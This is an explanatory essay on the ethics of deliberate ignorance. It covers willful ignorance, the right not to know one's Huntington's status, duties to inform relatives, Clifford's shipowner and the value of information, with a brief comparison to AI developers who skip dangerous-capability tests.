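# Deliberate ignorance of risks and the duty to look for them

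## What deliberate ignorance is and why its morality is disputed

Deliberate ignorance is the choice not to obtain, or not to use, information one could have. A person whose parent has Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease, may decide not to take the genetic test for it. An executive may hint to staff that results matter and that they need not mention their methods in meetings. Researchers may design a drug trial so that neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the placebo. The term covers all these cases and implies no blame.

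The morality of deliberate ignorance is disputed mainly when the missing information concerns a danger. Not knowing can spare a person years of dread, but it usually also means giving up the chance to avert the danger, which may harm someone else. Ethicists, doctors, lawyers and, more recently, people who work on artificial intelligence have faced this conflict, and they disagree about when ignorance is acceptable.

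### What counts as deliberate

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel define deliberate ignorance, in what has become the usual definition, as "the conscious individual or collective choice not to seek or use information" (quoted in Kornhauser, *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*). Kornhauser adds that they are most interested in cases where the information is easy to get and could be very useful.

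Both words in "deliberate ignorance" have more than one meaning. "Ignorance" can mean lacking knowledge, but it can also mean disregarding knowledge one has, as when a judge tells jurors to set aside testimony they have already heard. "Deliberate" can mean that someone reasoned through a choice, or only that she made it intentionally. Kornhauser asks whether a student who fills her timetable with psychology, economics and political science has chosen to be ignorant of physics. On Hertwig and Engel's wording the choice has to be conscious, so presumably she has chosen ignorance only if she thought of taking physics and decided against it.

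A person can be deliberately ignorant without knowing what she is missing. Columbus had no idea the Americas existed, but on Kornhauser's account he could have refused to sail and so stayed deliberately ignorant of whether the western seas were empty. Likewise, a person can decline to look for dangers without having a particular one in mind.

### The unchecked boiler

A woman owns a house with a gas boiler. A faulty boiler can fill a house with carbon monoxide, which people cannot see or smell and which can kill them in their sleep. A technician could check the boiler for a modest fee. She considers booking a check but decides against it. This is deliberate ignorance, but these facts are not enough to tell whether it is wrong.

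If she had never heard of carbon monoxide, or had meant to book the check and forgotten, she would lack the same information but would not have chosen to lack it. She might still be at fault. Lynch, in *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, borrows an example from the philosopher Holly Smith in which a doctor damages a premature baby's eyesight with a procedure. He would have known about the risk if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. The doctor was negligent, but he did not want to stay ignorant.

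Now suppose the technician has found a leak, and the owner persuades herself that he is drumming up business. This is self-deception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes as "a distinct kind of motivated irrationality". Many writers treat avoiding evidence as a form of self-deception. Lynch argues that they are wrong, because the self-deceiver has already met the unwelcome evidence and has to explain it away, while the person who avoids evidence tries not to encounter it. Someone can also be fully aware that she is avoiding a fact, but self-deception ends once she notices it. Nor does avoidance have to be irrational, since a boss who stays uninformed so that he can later deny knowledge may be acting rationally. Lynch does allow that one condition can turn into the other.

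Willful ignorance is narrower than deliberate ignorance. The stock example comes from the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. A friend warned Speer never to accept an invitation to inspect a concentration camp, and Speer wrote that he asked nobody why, because he did not want to know. (Whether he really knew so little is doubtful.) For the boiler, let a tenant complain of headaches that clear up whenever he leaves the house. The owner thinks of the boiler and does not call the technician. Lynch's analysis has six conditions, and she is willfully ignorant of the leak if and only if she meets them all:

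1. The boiler really is leaking.
2. She has a warranted suspicion that it is.
3. She knows of something she could do, or stop doing, that would settle the matter.
4. Finding out would not be exorbitantly demanding, either this once or as a regular practice.
5. She avoids finding out because she does not want to know.
6. She should know, or at least arguably should.

The suspicion must be neither too strong nor too weak. An owner who already believes that the boiler leaks is not ignorant of it, and one who is confident that it is sound has nothing to avoid. The suspicion also needs proper grounds, which a fortune-teller's warning would not provide. Because the definition also requires that the boiler really leaks, it has the odd result that an owner who avoids the check in the same spirit, but whose boiler turns out to be fine, is not willfully ignorant, although she took the same risk with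 her tenant.

The last condition makes the term a criticism. Lynch imagines a father who stays out of court while witnesses describe his daughter's murder. The father chooses not to know something very important to him, but nobody would call him willfully ignorant, because nobody thinks he ought to listen.

Wieland (2016), in *Willful Ignorance*, requires inconvenience rather than suspicion. The person could and should have considered some fact that implies wrongdoing, by herself or by someone else, but does not because knowing it would be inconvenient. A landlord might avoid thinking about her boiler because she wants to go on collecting rent without a repair bill, because she brushed off a complaint last winter and does not want to think about what that makes her, or because her brother installed it. Wieland does not require her to be aware of what she is doing, so a landlord who never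 lets the question arise can qualify. Lynch's version stays closer to the criminal law, from which he drew much of it, and makes an important distinction between owners who have had a warning and owners who have not.

### Tenants, and boilers beyond repair

If the owner lives alone, the person who chooses not to know is also the person who may die as a result, so the question is mostly about prudence and how far people may run their own lives. If she has tenants, the question becomes what she owes them, because she avoids the fee and the worry while they breathe air that may kill them.

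The psychologist Joachim Krueger and colleagues sort cases of deliberate ignorance by whether an individual or a collective makes the choice, and by whether its impact is individual or collective. With boilers in the cells, their grid looks like this:

| | Individual impact | Collective impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual agent** | An owner who lives alone skips the check | A landlord skips the check in a house full of tenants |
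| **Collective agent** | A family agrees not to have the boiler checked in the flat where the grandfather lives alone | A city council votes not to check the boilers in its housing |

Whether people chose the risk matters, as well as how many are affected. A landlord with a single tenant and an owner who lives alone each put one person at risk, but the tenant did not choose it. Collective agents are a further complication, because the people who decide may not be the people who stay ignorant. Kornhauser gives the example of a drug trial, where the experimenter makes a reasoned choice and the doctors and patients remain ignorant. In a housing association, the repair crew might have a suspicion that never reaches the board, perhaps because the board has made it clear that it would rather not hear.

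Even if the boiler is beyond repair, the owner can turn it off, fit an alarm or move the tenants out. A bad result is therefore still an actionable finding, meaning one that allows a useful response that nobody would have chosen without it. But if she has already shut the boiler down and ordered a new one, a check may be worth nothing to her, even if the old boiler is lethal, because she would do the same whatever it showed. The value of information is how much better she can expect to do by deciding after she learns something than by deciding before.

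Cases in which no response is possible are rarer than they seem. Lynch describes a man, Burke, who stays away from the doctor although his symptoms point either to something harmless or to an incurable, usually fatal disease. Lynch thinks Burke may well be entitled to stay away, but also that he arguably should find out, if only to put his affairs in order. A boiler case with no possible response would have to be something like a test on a unit scrapped years ago, which could show only that former tenants had breathed the gas. If medicine could do nothing for them, the argument for testing would be about whether they had a claim to the truth rather than about preventing harm.

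### Inquiry after a suspicion, screening without one

The tenant's headaches give the landlord a reason to check this boiler in particular. Following up a sign like that is inquiry, whereas screening is a systematic search among people or things that show no sign of the hazard.

Some invented figures illustrate the gap. Suppose a check costs £100, catches every leak and wrongly condemns 2 in 100 sound boilers. If 1 in 5 boilers leaks where a tenant has headaches, a thousand checks there find 200 leaks, at £500 per leak, and raise 16 false alarms. If only 1 in 1,000 leaks where there is no sign of trouble, a thousand checks find one leak, for £100,000, and raise about 20 false alarms, so nearly every owner told of a leak has a sound boiler. Screening may still be worth the money, since many people would pay £100,000 to save a household. But that is a decision about a whole population of boilers,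 and it is hard to hold any one owner responsible for it.

A duty to look for risks also has no obvious stopping point. The owner who must check the boiler without any sign of trouble must presumably check the wiring, the roof and the pipes too. Lynch makes the same point with a shopper who wonders whether the firm that makes a toothbrush is a nasty one. An internet search would settle it, but if he owes that search for the toothbrush, he owes it for everything else he buys. Hartford argues in *How Much Should a Person Know?* that a duty to know that seems right in each individual case demands too much across all of them, while a duty light enough to live with demands too little in the individual case.

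Much of the appeal of tying the duty to suspicion is that it shortens the list of risks a person must look for. But this works poorly for hazards that give little warning, such as carbon monoxide, where the first sign may be a death. It also lets a landlord who would rather not know avoid the duty by not visiting the house and not answering the tenant's calls, so that he never becomes suspicious.

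### Duty, blame and force

Arguments about cases like these often fail to separate three questions, which can have different answers: whether the owner has a duty to find out, whether she is to blame if she breaches it, and whether other people may force the knowledge on her.

In *Ethics of ignorance*, Wieland (2020) finds the simplest accounts of the duty to inquire inadequate. A duty to question all of one's beliefs is poor advice, and a duty to reflect to a reasonable degree is too vague to help. More promising proposals derive the duty to inquire from other duties. The landlord, for example, has a duty to check because she must not poison her tenants and cannot reliably avoid doing so otherwise.

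Breaching an obligation to inform oneself is not enough to make a person blameworthy. The running example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) is John, who works at a fitness centre and presses a wall button he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who was standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. Perhaps John had breached his obligation by throwing away the staff booklet unread. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person unaware that what she does later is wrong.

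Philosophers disagree about what else culpable ignorance requires. Volitionists hold that people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. Attributionists hold that people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. A landlord who has never thought about her tenants' safety is not culpable on the volitionist view, but may well be on the attributionist one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how volitionism can leave very little blame for anybody. If John did not realise that he should keep the booklet, a volitionist has to look for an earlier fault that he committed knowingly, and then perhaps for another before that. A landlord who thinks "I really ought to get that looked at" but doesn't because she fears the answer is an easier case, since she can be culpable on both views.

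Some philosophers hold that a person can be blameworthy even without breaching a duty, because blame depends on whether she believes she is doing wrong. On that view, a landlord who believes she is shirking a gas check is blameworthy even if, unknown to her, the gas company did one last week.

Whether anyone may enforce a check is a further question. A council may have good reason to inspect every rented house, including those of blameless landlords. But friends of the owner who lives alone may have no business arranging a boiler check behind her back and telling her the result, even if they think she is foolish and owes it to her children to have one.

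### AI models and the views in dispute

An AI developer is an organisation that builds AI models, which are computer programs that get their abilities from training on huge amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. So the developer may not know what a model can do until somebody tests it. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause grave harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

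A developer that skips such tests seems more like the landlord than the owner who lives alone, because other people bear much of the risk. It is harder to say whether the developer is like a landlord who suspects a problem or one who doesn't.

The main positions on these cases are:

- People have a right not to know certain things about themselves, and health professionals in particular must respect it.
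- Anyone who puts others at risk must first find out, as the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford argued with his story of a shipowner who stifled his doubts about an old ship and let it sail.
- Choosing ignorance can be as blameworthy as acting with knowledge, an idea that criminal lawyers know as willful blindness.
- Institutions owe people screening only when someone can act on the result.
- People should not go looking for some dangers, because the findings would be dangerous themselves.
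- AI developers have a duty to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and those that do not are in much the same position as the landlord.

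## The claim that people have a right not to know

A right not to know is a claim against other people, usually health professionals, not to be told certain things about oneself. Huntington's disease has long been the standard example and is still the best case for the right.

### Huntington's disease and the predictive test

Huntington's disease comes from a fault in a single gene, in which the DNA letters CAG repeat too many times. Most people have about 18 to 20 repeats, and people with the disease have at least 36, according to the clinical primer *Huntington's disease*. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the fault. The disease affects movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually begin in the 30s or 40s, according to the editorial *A new hope for patients with Huntington's disease?* (2025).

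Healthy adults from affected families can take a predictive test that counts the repeats in a blood sample. *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease* explains that anyone with more than 39 repeats will develop Huntington's disease if she lives long enough, and that anyone with a normal count will not. Counts just below 40 leave some doubt. The test cannot show when symptoms will start, how severe they will be or how fast they will progress, which *Exploring mutation carriers’ preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions* describes as a new layer of uncertainty for carriers.

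Most people at risk do not take the test. The clinical primer puts the share who ask for it at under 20%, and *It’s being part of the big picture* puts it at about 15 to 26%. The primer attributes this mainly to the lack of a treatment that changes the course of the disease. Some people also worry about the effect on their children or fear a bad result, according to *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*. Declining seems to be the usual choice, but not everyone without a result has chosen ignorance. Presumably some are putting the test off and others have never thought about it.

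A treatment might change that. The closest is AMT-130, a gene therapy that surgeons deliver into the brain in a single operation to lower production of the harmful protein. In September 2025 its maker, uniQure, reported that over three years the disease had progressed 75% more slowly in high-dose patients than in matched untreated people from a separate study. Only 12 high-dose patients had reached three years (*Huntington's disease clinical trials update*, 2025). At four years the estimated slowing was 44% and not statistically significant (HDBuzz, *AMT-130 at Four Years*). The US drug regulator, the FDA, has accepted uniQure's application and aims to decide by 1 May 2027, and the company is preparing a trial with about 200 participants (HDBuzz, *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*).

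Even if the FDA approves AMT-130, the case for taking the predictive test may not change much. The trial enrolled people in the early stages of the disease, and people like them can learn from their symptoms that they have it. A drug that worked only before symptoms appeared would strengthen the case more, because carriers could not benefit from it without knowing their status. Dolgin (2026), in *Genes offer new clues to stopping Huntington’s disease in its tracks*, describes a new generation of therapies that aim at the gap between the molecular process and its effects on the nervous system. One drug candidate, LQT-23, targets the lengthening of the CAG stretch in a patient's cells, but *Huntington's disease clinical trials update* (2026) lists it as still in preclinical development.

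So for now, a person who declines the test misses no treatment that would slow the disease, but she does give up information she could use to plan her work, savings and family.

### What the right covers

Article 10 of the Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine entitles everyone to know any information collected about their health. But it also provides that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed" (quoted in Hofmann, 2016, *Incidental findings of uncertain significance*). The World Medical Association recognises a similar right not to know if the patient explicitly asks for it, except where another person's life depends on telling the patient. These provisions assume somebody who can express a wish, so they do little to settle questions about newborn screening.

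The right is also narrower than its name suggests. Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, imagine that John learns he has Huntington's disease and tells his daughter Jane. Jane now knows something about her own risk that she may not have wanted to know, but John has not violated her right, because she holds it only against people who deal with her in a professional role, such as her doctors. People who use the right also don't always want to stay ignorant. Someone may just want to hear the news from her family, or at a time of her own choosing.

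### The argument from harm

The simplest defence of the right is that bad news can hurt people. *Living with Risk, Aging with Uncertainty* (Mariano Juárez, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of people who knew their genetic risk of Huntington's before they were diagnosed from symptoms. Some grieved in advance, lost their sense of who they were, or constantly checked their bodies for early signs. The review drew on interviews and case studies, so it shows that these reactions can happen but not how often. The information can also cause practical harm. British insurers may ask for a predictive Huntington's result when a customer wants more than £500,000 of cover. Davies and Savulescu also cite research on women who were assaulted or driven to suicide after people discovered that they had HIV.

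The bioethicist Benjamin Berkman and colleagues reply that the harms of unwanted medical knowledge are often "transient and mild" (quoted in Davies 2020, *The right not to know and the obligation to know*). In *Is There a Right Not to Know Genetic Information about Oneself?*, Berkman considers a patient who has her whole genome sequenced to diagnose a rare disorder and ticks a box declining any other findings. Her doctors then find that she has a high risk of a hereditary colon cancer, which they can treat if they catch it early but which is nearly always fatal if they catch it late. Berkman thinks they should tell her, and that doctors should return findings like this by default without asking whether patients would rather not know.

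In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended much the same for a short list of serious, treatable conditions. Most commentators objected strongly, some calling the policy paternalistic, and the College changed it to let patients opt out.

Berkman says his argument does not apply to Huntington's. He limits it to strongly supported findings about serious diseases, where a medical response can prevent or reduce the harm. So someone can accept what he says about colon cancer and still defend a person who refuses the Huntington's test.

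It can also be hard to judge whether a finding belongs in Berkman's category. Hofmann cites a case from the *New York Times* in which Jennifer, a healthy woman of 39, agreed to some extra cancer tests. The tests found a mutation linked to stomach cancer. Doctors often advise carriers with a family history of the disease to have their stomachs removed, but nobody knew what the mutation meant for a woman without that history. Hofmann thinks people should be free to stay ignorant of results like Jennifer's, which are neither accurate nor actionable.

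The harm argument therefore supports a strong right not to know about Huntington's, at least for now, and a much weaker one for a treatable cancer. It can also support telling people their results. Schaefer and Savulescu (2018) point out in *The Right to Know* that uncertainty causes anxiety too, and that a person who overestimates her risk of dementia may be afraid for no reason. They think people are usually well placed to judge which would be worse for them, which is a reason to ask patients rather than assume they want silence.

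### Does refusing to know respect autonomy or undermine it?

Autonomy means governing one's own life, and both sides appeal to it. Roberto Andorno defends the right not to know with the example of Peter, who joins a study of mutations that may cause Alzheimer's disease but does not want his own result. If the researchers tell him anyway because they think it is good for him, they override his choice about what to know, which is paternalism.

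The philosopher Rosamond Rhodes argues that autonomy cannot justify a right not to know. A person who stays ignorant of relevant facts is, in Rhodes's words, "choosing to leave whatever happens to chance". Rhodes argues that if people have a right to determine their own course because they are autonomous, autonomy cannot also justify leaving that course undetermined. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood agree. People make many choices that limit their autonomy, but Harris and Keywood think going without crucial facts does a different kind of damage, because someone who lacks the information she needs to make life choices cannot govern herself at all. They conclude in *Ignorance information and autonomy* (2001) that autonomy favours giving information over withholding it in most circumstances.

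Even if this is correct, it removes only one defence of the right. The right might still be justified by the harm that unwanted knowledge can cause, or by privacy, as the legal scholar Graeme Laurie has proposed.

Matti Häyry and Tuija Takala suggest that the two sides mean different things by autonomy. One side follows John Stuart Mill and means the freedom to decide as one pleases, even irrationally, in matters that do not harm others. The other draws loosely on Kant and means a duty to make informed decisions out of self-respect. Peter is exercising his autonomy in Mill's sense but neglecting it in the Kantian sense.

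Davies and Savulescu argue that neither idea establishes as much as its supporters claim. Mill himself says that a bystander may seize a traveller who is about to cross an unsafe bridge in order to warn him, since the traveller presumably does not want to fall into the river. The bystander must let him cross once he understands the danger. So even on Mill's view, a choice has to be somewhat informed. Suppose a doctor tells a patient only that something has come up in her test results, and she refuses to hear any more. She has almost no idea what she is refusing, and Davies and Savulescu do not think her choice is even minimally informed.

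A person at risk of Huntington's is in a much better position. She can know all about the disease and her 50% odds, and decide on that basis not to learn whether she inherited the mutation. Jonathan Herring and Charles Foster, among others, reply to Rhodes that the decision to remain ignorant can be autonomous even if it makes some later decisions less so.

Davies and Savulescu argue against the Kantian side by comparing two people who do not know whether they carry the Huntington's gene. Elizabeth lived in the nineteenth century, before any test existed, and Joe is alive today and refuses the test. If Joe is not autonomous because he lacks the result, then neither was Elizabeth, nor anyone else of her time. If a Kantian answers that only obtainable information counts, then Elizabeth was autonomous and Joe is not, although he may know everything she knew and more. Davies and Savulescu conclude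 that autonomy comes in degrees and that people need enough of it rather than as much as possible.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks that ignorance destroys autonomy. It is less effective against the milder objection that one blood test would inform most of Joe's adult decisions and that "enough" ought to include it. Davies and Savulescu don't settle how much is enough, and they raise an awkward case. The traveller already knows that the bridge is rickety, and an engineer who has tested it offers to tell him whether it will hold his weight. Refusing to hear the answer seems bizarre, unless he has to cross either way.

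Some people at risk of Huntington's may have such a reason. Davies and Savulescu describe a woman who badly wants children and knows she would feel unable to have them after a diagnosis of a serious genetic condition. Her choice not to know may well be autonomous. But if the condition is Huntington's and her own risk is 50%, each child would have a one in four chance of inheriting it and no say in her choice.

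### An obligation to know and a right to refuse

Davies accepts that patients sometimes ought to find out, but denies that this permits doctors to tell them. The argument starts from the premise that people may live as they like, but if they can pursue the same goal with less burden on others, they ought to. In a country with publicly funded health care, a patient who refuses to hear about a treatable condition may become sicker and more expensive to treat, and other people pay for it. If she had no good reason to refuse, she has placed an unreasonable burden on them, and so had an obligation to know.

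This obligation does not apply where knowing could not make the illness easier to treat, so a person does not owe it to the health system to take the Huntington's test, although she may owe it to her family. It also does not apply where ignorance protects her from something serious enough to justify the cost.

Rhodes thinks that an obligation to know would rule out a right to remain ignorant. Davies replies that the patient owes the obligation to her fellow citizens but holds the right against her doctors. People have many obligations that nobody may force them to fulfil, such as not deliberately giving tourists wrong directions. Similarly, a man who hides his infertility from his wife while she is trying to conceive wrongs her, but it does not follow that his doctor may force him to tell her.

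Doctors should respect even a wrongful refusal, because they usually cannot tell whether the patient has a good reason for it and because it is not their job to enforce all of a patient's moral obligations. Davies borrows the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea of a right to do wrong, according to which it can be morally best to protect people from interference even when they are acting badly. The protection need not be absolute, and it does not stop a doctor from explaining in general terms what harm ignorance might do.

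This account has a consequence that Davies calls almost paradoxical. A burden is unreasonable only if the patient could have foreseen it. A patient who knows nothing about her health cannot foresee what a refusal might lead to, while one who has heard just enough to realise that refusing is risky acquires an obligation to learn the rest. A patient can therefore avoid the obligation by avoiding that initial information. The landlord who never visits her house, so that she never becomes suspicious of the boiler, uses the same loophole. General warnings from doctors would narrow it, since few patients could then claim they had no idea that refusing was risky.

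Four commentaries appeared alongside the paper, and Davies answered them in *‘The right not to know and the obligation to know’, response*. Berkman objected that information lowers costs only if the patient acts on it, and that Davies does not want to force patients to act. Davies replied that patients can also have an obligation to act, even if no one is entitled to force them. He added that someone with a reasonable chance of having such an obligation ought to find out whether she has it. This goes further than the original argument, because a reasonable chance may be enough even when nothing specific has come up.

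Harris repeated that autonomy cannot support ignorance, and added that a legal right not to know would restrict doctors' freedom to speak the truth, when truth is a complete defence against libel. Davies thinks confidentiality is a better comparison than libel, because a doctor who publishes a patient's records cannot excuse herself by saying they are accurate. This seems right, although confidentiality keeps information from third parties, while a right not to know keeps it from the patient, who may need it.

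Aisha Deslandes called refusing relevant information a kind of "bad faith", Sartre's term for denying one's own freedom. Davies finds this overstated, since a person who skips one test still makes choices in the rest of her life. Lisa Dive and Ainsley Newson objected that patients have a preference not to know, rather than a right, and that it should be weighed against other considerations. *From a Right to a Preference* (Dive 2021) develops that view. Davies insists that it is a right, though not an absolute one, so a doctor needs an especially weighty reason to override a refusal. In many cases the two views would lead to the same decision.

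### Sexual partners and relatives

Harris and Keywood imagine someone who does not want to know his HIV status but wants to go on having sex. His ignorance puts his partners at risk, so he cannot defend it as a private matter. But it is not obvious what his doctor may do. If he has declined the test, the doctor has no result to disclose and could get one only by testing him against his will. If the doctor already has a positive result, telling him is a much smaller step. Youngs and Simmonds, two hospital doctors, considered whether to override an adult's wish not to know an HIV result. They found no very strong presumption in favour of silence, and would weigh the patient's interest in not knowing against the harms and benefits to him and others.

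He might also protect his partners without learning whether he has HIV, by taking the precautions he would take if he knew he had it. Davies allows for this in general, because when ignorance is wrong, it is usually because of what people go on to do, and some patients can follow medical advice without hearing the diagnosis. The man must then either find out or behave as though he had HIV.

Genetic information is a harder case, because relatives share genes and one person's result can reveal another's. A woman whose grandfather had Huntington's, and whose father has decided not to take the test, has a 25% risk of carrying the gene. If she tests positive, her father almost certainly carries it too, and he may find out just from how she behaves. It is hard to satisfy both her wish to know and his wish not to. On Davies's account, she would not violate his right by telling him, since he holds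 it only against professionals, but she might still treat him badly.

Australian clinicians recently received clearer guidance on contacting a patient's relatives. *Clinicians’ discretion to contact patients’ at‐risk relatives about their genetic risk* (Tiller and Otlowski, 2025) gives the example of an invented patient, Cassie, who carries a BRCA1 variant that greatly increases her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her sister Molly does not know that she has a 50% chance of carrying it too. The sisters get on badly, so Cassie asks her clinician to write to Molly. In May 2025 the national privacy regulator confirmed that the clinician may take Molly's contact details from Cassie and use them if the clinician reasonably believes this is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to Molly's life, health or safety. Separate guidelines already allowed clinicians to warn relatives in some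 cases even when the patient refused consent.

The guidance gives clinicians discretion without imposing a duty, and the regulator states that it does not intend to make them track down every relative at high risk. There is some evidence that writing to relatives directly is effective. In a randomised study in South Australia between 2001 and 2004, the share of relatives who took a genetic test almost doubled when the clinic contacted them itself.

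Tiller and Otlowski do not think a right not to know rules out contacting relatives directly. Australian privacy legislation contains no such right, and the usual alternative, a letter that the patient passes on, gives relatives no more chance to refuse. In a survey of 1,030 Australians, the overwhelming majority wanted to hear about genetic risks that medicine could do something about. This is good evidence about most people, but it does not help the few who would rather not hear. Asking Molly whether she wants to know about a family cancer risk would more or less tell her that there is one.

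Still, the letter tells Molly only that she may be at risk, and she can decline the test. But if Davies is right, reading it may also give her an obligation she did not have before. Huntington's presumably falls outside the guidance at present, because telling a relative does not reduce the threat to her health. A drug that worked before symptoms appeared could bring the disease within the guidance.

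### Hazards to strangers

The landlord with the unchecked boiler cannot appeal to the right. She is avoiding information about a boiler, not about her own body or future, and her tenants breathe the gas. Mill's kind of autonomy extends only to matters that do not harm others. The harm argument does not help her much either, since her worry and the repair bill are small compared with the danger to her tenants.

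A bus driver who has had blackouts is a less clear case, because the information he is avoiding is about himself. His doctor may have reason to respect his wish not to hear a diagnosis, but that does not entitle him to drive. He can stay ignorant if he gives up driving, but if he continues, he has a duty to find out what is causing the blackouts before putting other people at risk, even if he dreads the answer.

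## The claim that anyone who puts others at risk must first find out

The bus driver's duty is one case of a more general claim, that nobody may expose other people to a danger without first finding out how serious it is. W. K. Clifford gave the classic argument for this claim in an 1876 paper, published in 1877.

### Clifford's shipowner

Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* describes a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that it was not well built and has often needed repairs, and he wonders whether he ought to pay for an overhaul. The doubt makes him unhappy, so he talks himself out of it. He tells himself that the ship has come through plenty of storms, that Providence will surely protect the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. He sincerely believes that the ship is safe by the time it sails, and he collects the insurance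 when it sinks.

Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The shipowner's sincere belief that the ship was safe is no defence, because he had no right to it on the evidence he had. He had acquired it by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them.

Clifford then changes the story so that the ship is sound and arrives safely, on this voyage and many others. He thinks the owner is exactly as guilty as before and "would only have been not found out", because in both versions the wrong lies in how the owner came to believe that the ship was safe. Lynch's definition of willful ignorance leaves out an owner whose boiler turns out to be fine. If Clifford is right, she has done the same wrong as an owner whose boiler leaks, whether or not we call it willful ignorance.

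Clifford partly accepts the objection that the owner's mistake was to let the ship sail, and that his belief harmed nobody. Even a man who cannot help being certain can have his ship examined, so his certainty never releases him from the duty to investigate. But he adds that someone who already believes the ship is sound, or wants to, cannot investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. He also thinks that no belief is private, because beliefs affect later actions and spread to other people. He concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

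The case of the ship cannot support so broad a claim. The Spectator complained in January 1877 that Clifford was hardly justified in using the shipowner to illustrate the wickedness of credulity. The complaint seems fair, since the owner's conduct is shocking mostly because he risked other people's lives while his own loss was insured. Someone who believes on thin evidence that her grandmother once met Brahms has done nothing comparable. But the narrower claim, that the owner owed the emigrants an inspection, does not depend on Clifford's general view of belief.

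### What an inspection is worth

Suppose that a voyage is worth 10 if the ship is sound and −100 if it is not, counting everyone's gains and losses. There is a 5% chance that the ship is unsound, and keeping it in port is worth 0. Sailing without an inspection is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. With a free and perfect inspection, the ship sails only if it is sound, which is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, so the inspection adds 5.

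All of that 5 comes from the one ship in twenty that stays in port, so an owner who would sail whatever the inspection found gains nothing from it.

A stronger suspicion does not always make an inspection more valuable. If the chance that the ship is unsound is 1 in 1,000, the inspection is worth only 0.1. Its value rises to about 9 at a chance of 1 in 11, when sailing without one stops being worthwhile. Above that, the value falls because a sensible owner would keep an uninspected ship in port anyway, and at a chance of 50% it is down to 5.

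In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a decision made after a free observation always has at least as high an expected value as one made without it, and a higher one if there is any chance that the observation will affect the decision (as stated in Skyrms, *The Value of Knowledge*). According to Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Janina Hosiasson had already proved this in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s.

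The proof takes a few lines. Let *a* stand for any act open to the person who is deciding, and *e* for any possible result of the test. P(*e*) is the probability of result *e*, and U(*a* | *e*) is the expected value of act *a* given that result. If she decides now, she must pick a single act for all the possible results, so the most she can expect is

max over *a* of [ sum over *e* of P(*e*) × U(*a* | *e*) ].

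If she waits for the result, she can pick the best act for each one, and she can expect

sum over *e* of [ P(*e*) × max over *a* of U(*a* | *e*) ].

Whatever the result, she can still choose the act she would choose now, so the best act given that result is at least as good. The average value of waiting, weighted by the probabilities of the results, is therefore at least as high as that of deciding now. It is higher if some result that might occur would make another act better. For the ship, the act she would choose now is sailing, and the result "unsound" would make it better to stay in port.

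The theorem concerns what a person can expect on average, so a true piece of information can still leave her worse off in a particular case. Pettigrew imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she plans to stay in. Then she learns that it is not raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so she goes out, finds that it is windy and gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had by staying in.

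The proof also relies on several assumptions:

- The information is free, and not only in money. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, explain that "free" excludes anything the person regards as a cost, including time and lost opportunities.
- Looking changes neither the facts nor the available options. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure that it is, because he lit it a little while ago to check.
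- The person knows that she will revise her probabilities correctly in light of the result and then choose the best act.
- She ranks risky options by their expected value.
- The possible results exclude one another, and she will learn exactly which of them is true.

Now suppose the owner is insured and collects 10 whether the ship arrives or sinks. An inspection that could stop the voyage would lower his expected return from 10 to 9.5, because he earns nothing when the ship stays in port.

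| | Sail without looking | Inspect, and sail only if sound |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 10 | 9.5 |
| Everyone else, including the insurer | −5.5 | 0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 9.5 |

The owner gains 0.5 by not looking, and everyone else loses 5.5. This is consistent with Good's theorem. If the owner could inspect the ship and sail regardless of the result, he would expect 10 whether or not he inspected. Inspecting leaves him worse off only because a bad result may keep him from sailing, either because the harbour authorities stop him or because he feels it would be wrong to sail. But the theorem gives him no selfish reason to look. It supports an inspection only if he counts the losses of the people on board, and whether he must count them is a moral question.

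### Where the duty comes from

The owner's duty to inspect his ship, like the landlord's duty to check her boiler, seems to come from another duty, in his case the duty not to drown his passengers. Holly Smith calls such duties derivative.

The duty to find out first is easy to understand if duties depend on the facts. An unsound ship should stay in port whatever anyone believes about it, and the owner can find out whether his ship is unsound by inspecting it. But Smith (2014) points out in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* that people often know too little to apply a moral theory of this sort. Many theorists therefore make duties depend on what the person believes.

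On such a theory, the owner's duty might be to keep in port any ship that he believes is unsound. An owner who inspects his ship, finds rot and cancels the voyage has fulfilled this duty. But an owner who lets his ship sail without inspecting it or believing it is unsound has not breached the duty either, so it is unclear why he should have inspected it.

*Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* (Swenson 2016) quotes Smith's own example of Claire, a manager who has to lay off either Max or Mina. Justice requires her to lay off the less productive one or, if she does not know who that is, the more recent hire, Max. She could find out who is less productive. She will do her duty either way, by laying off that person if she finds out and Max if she does not.

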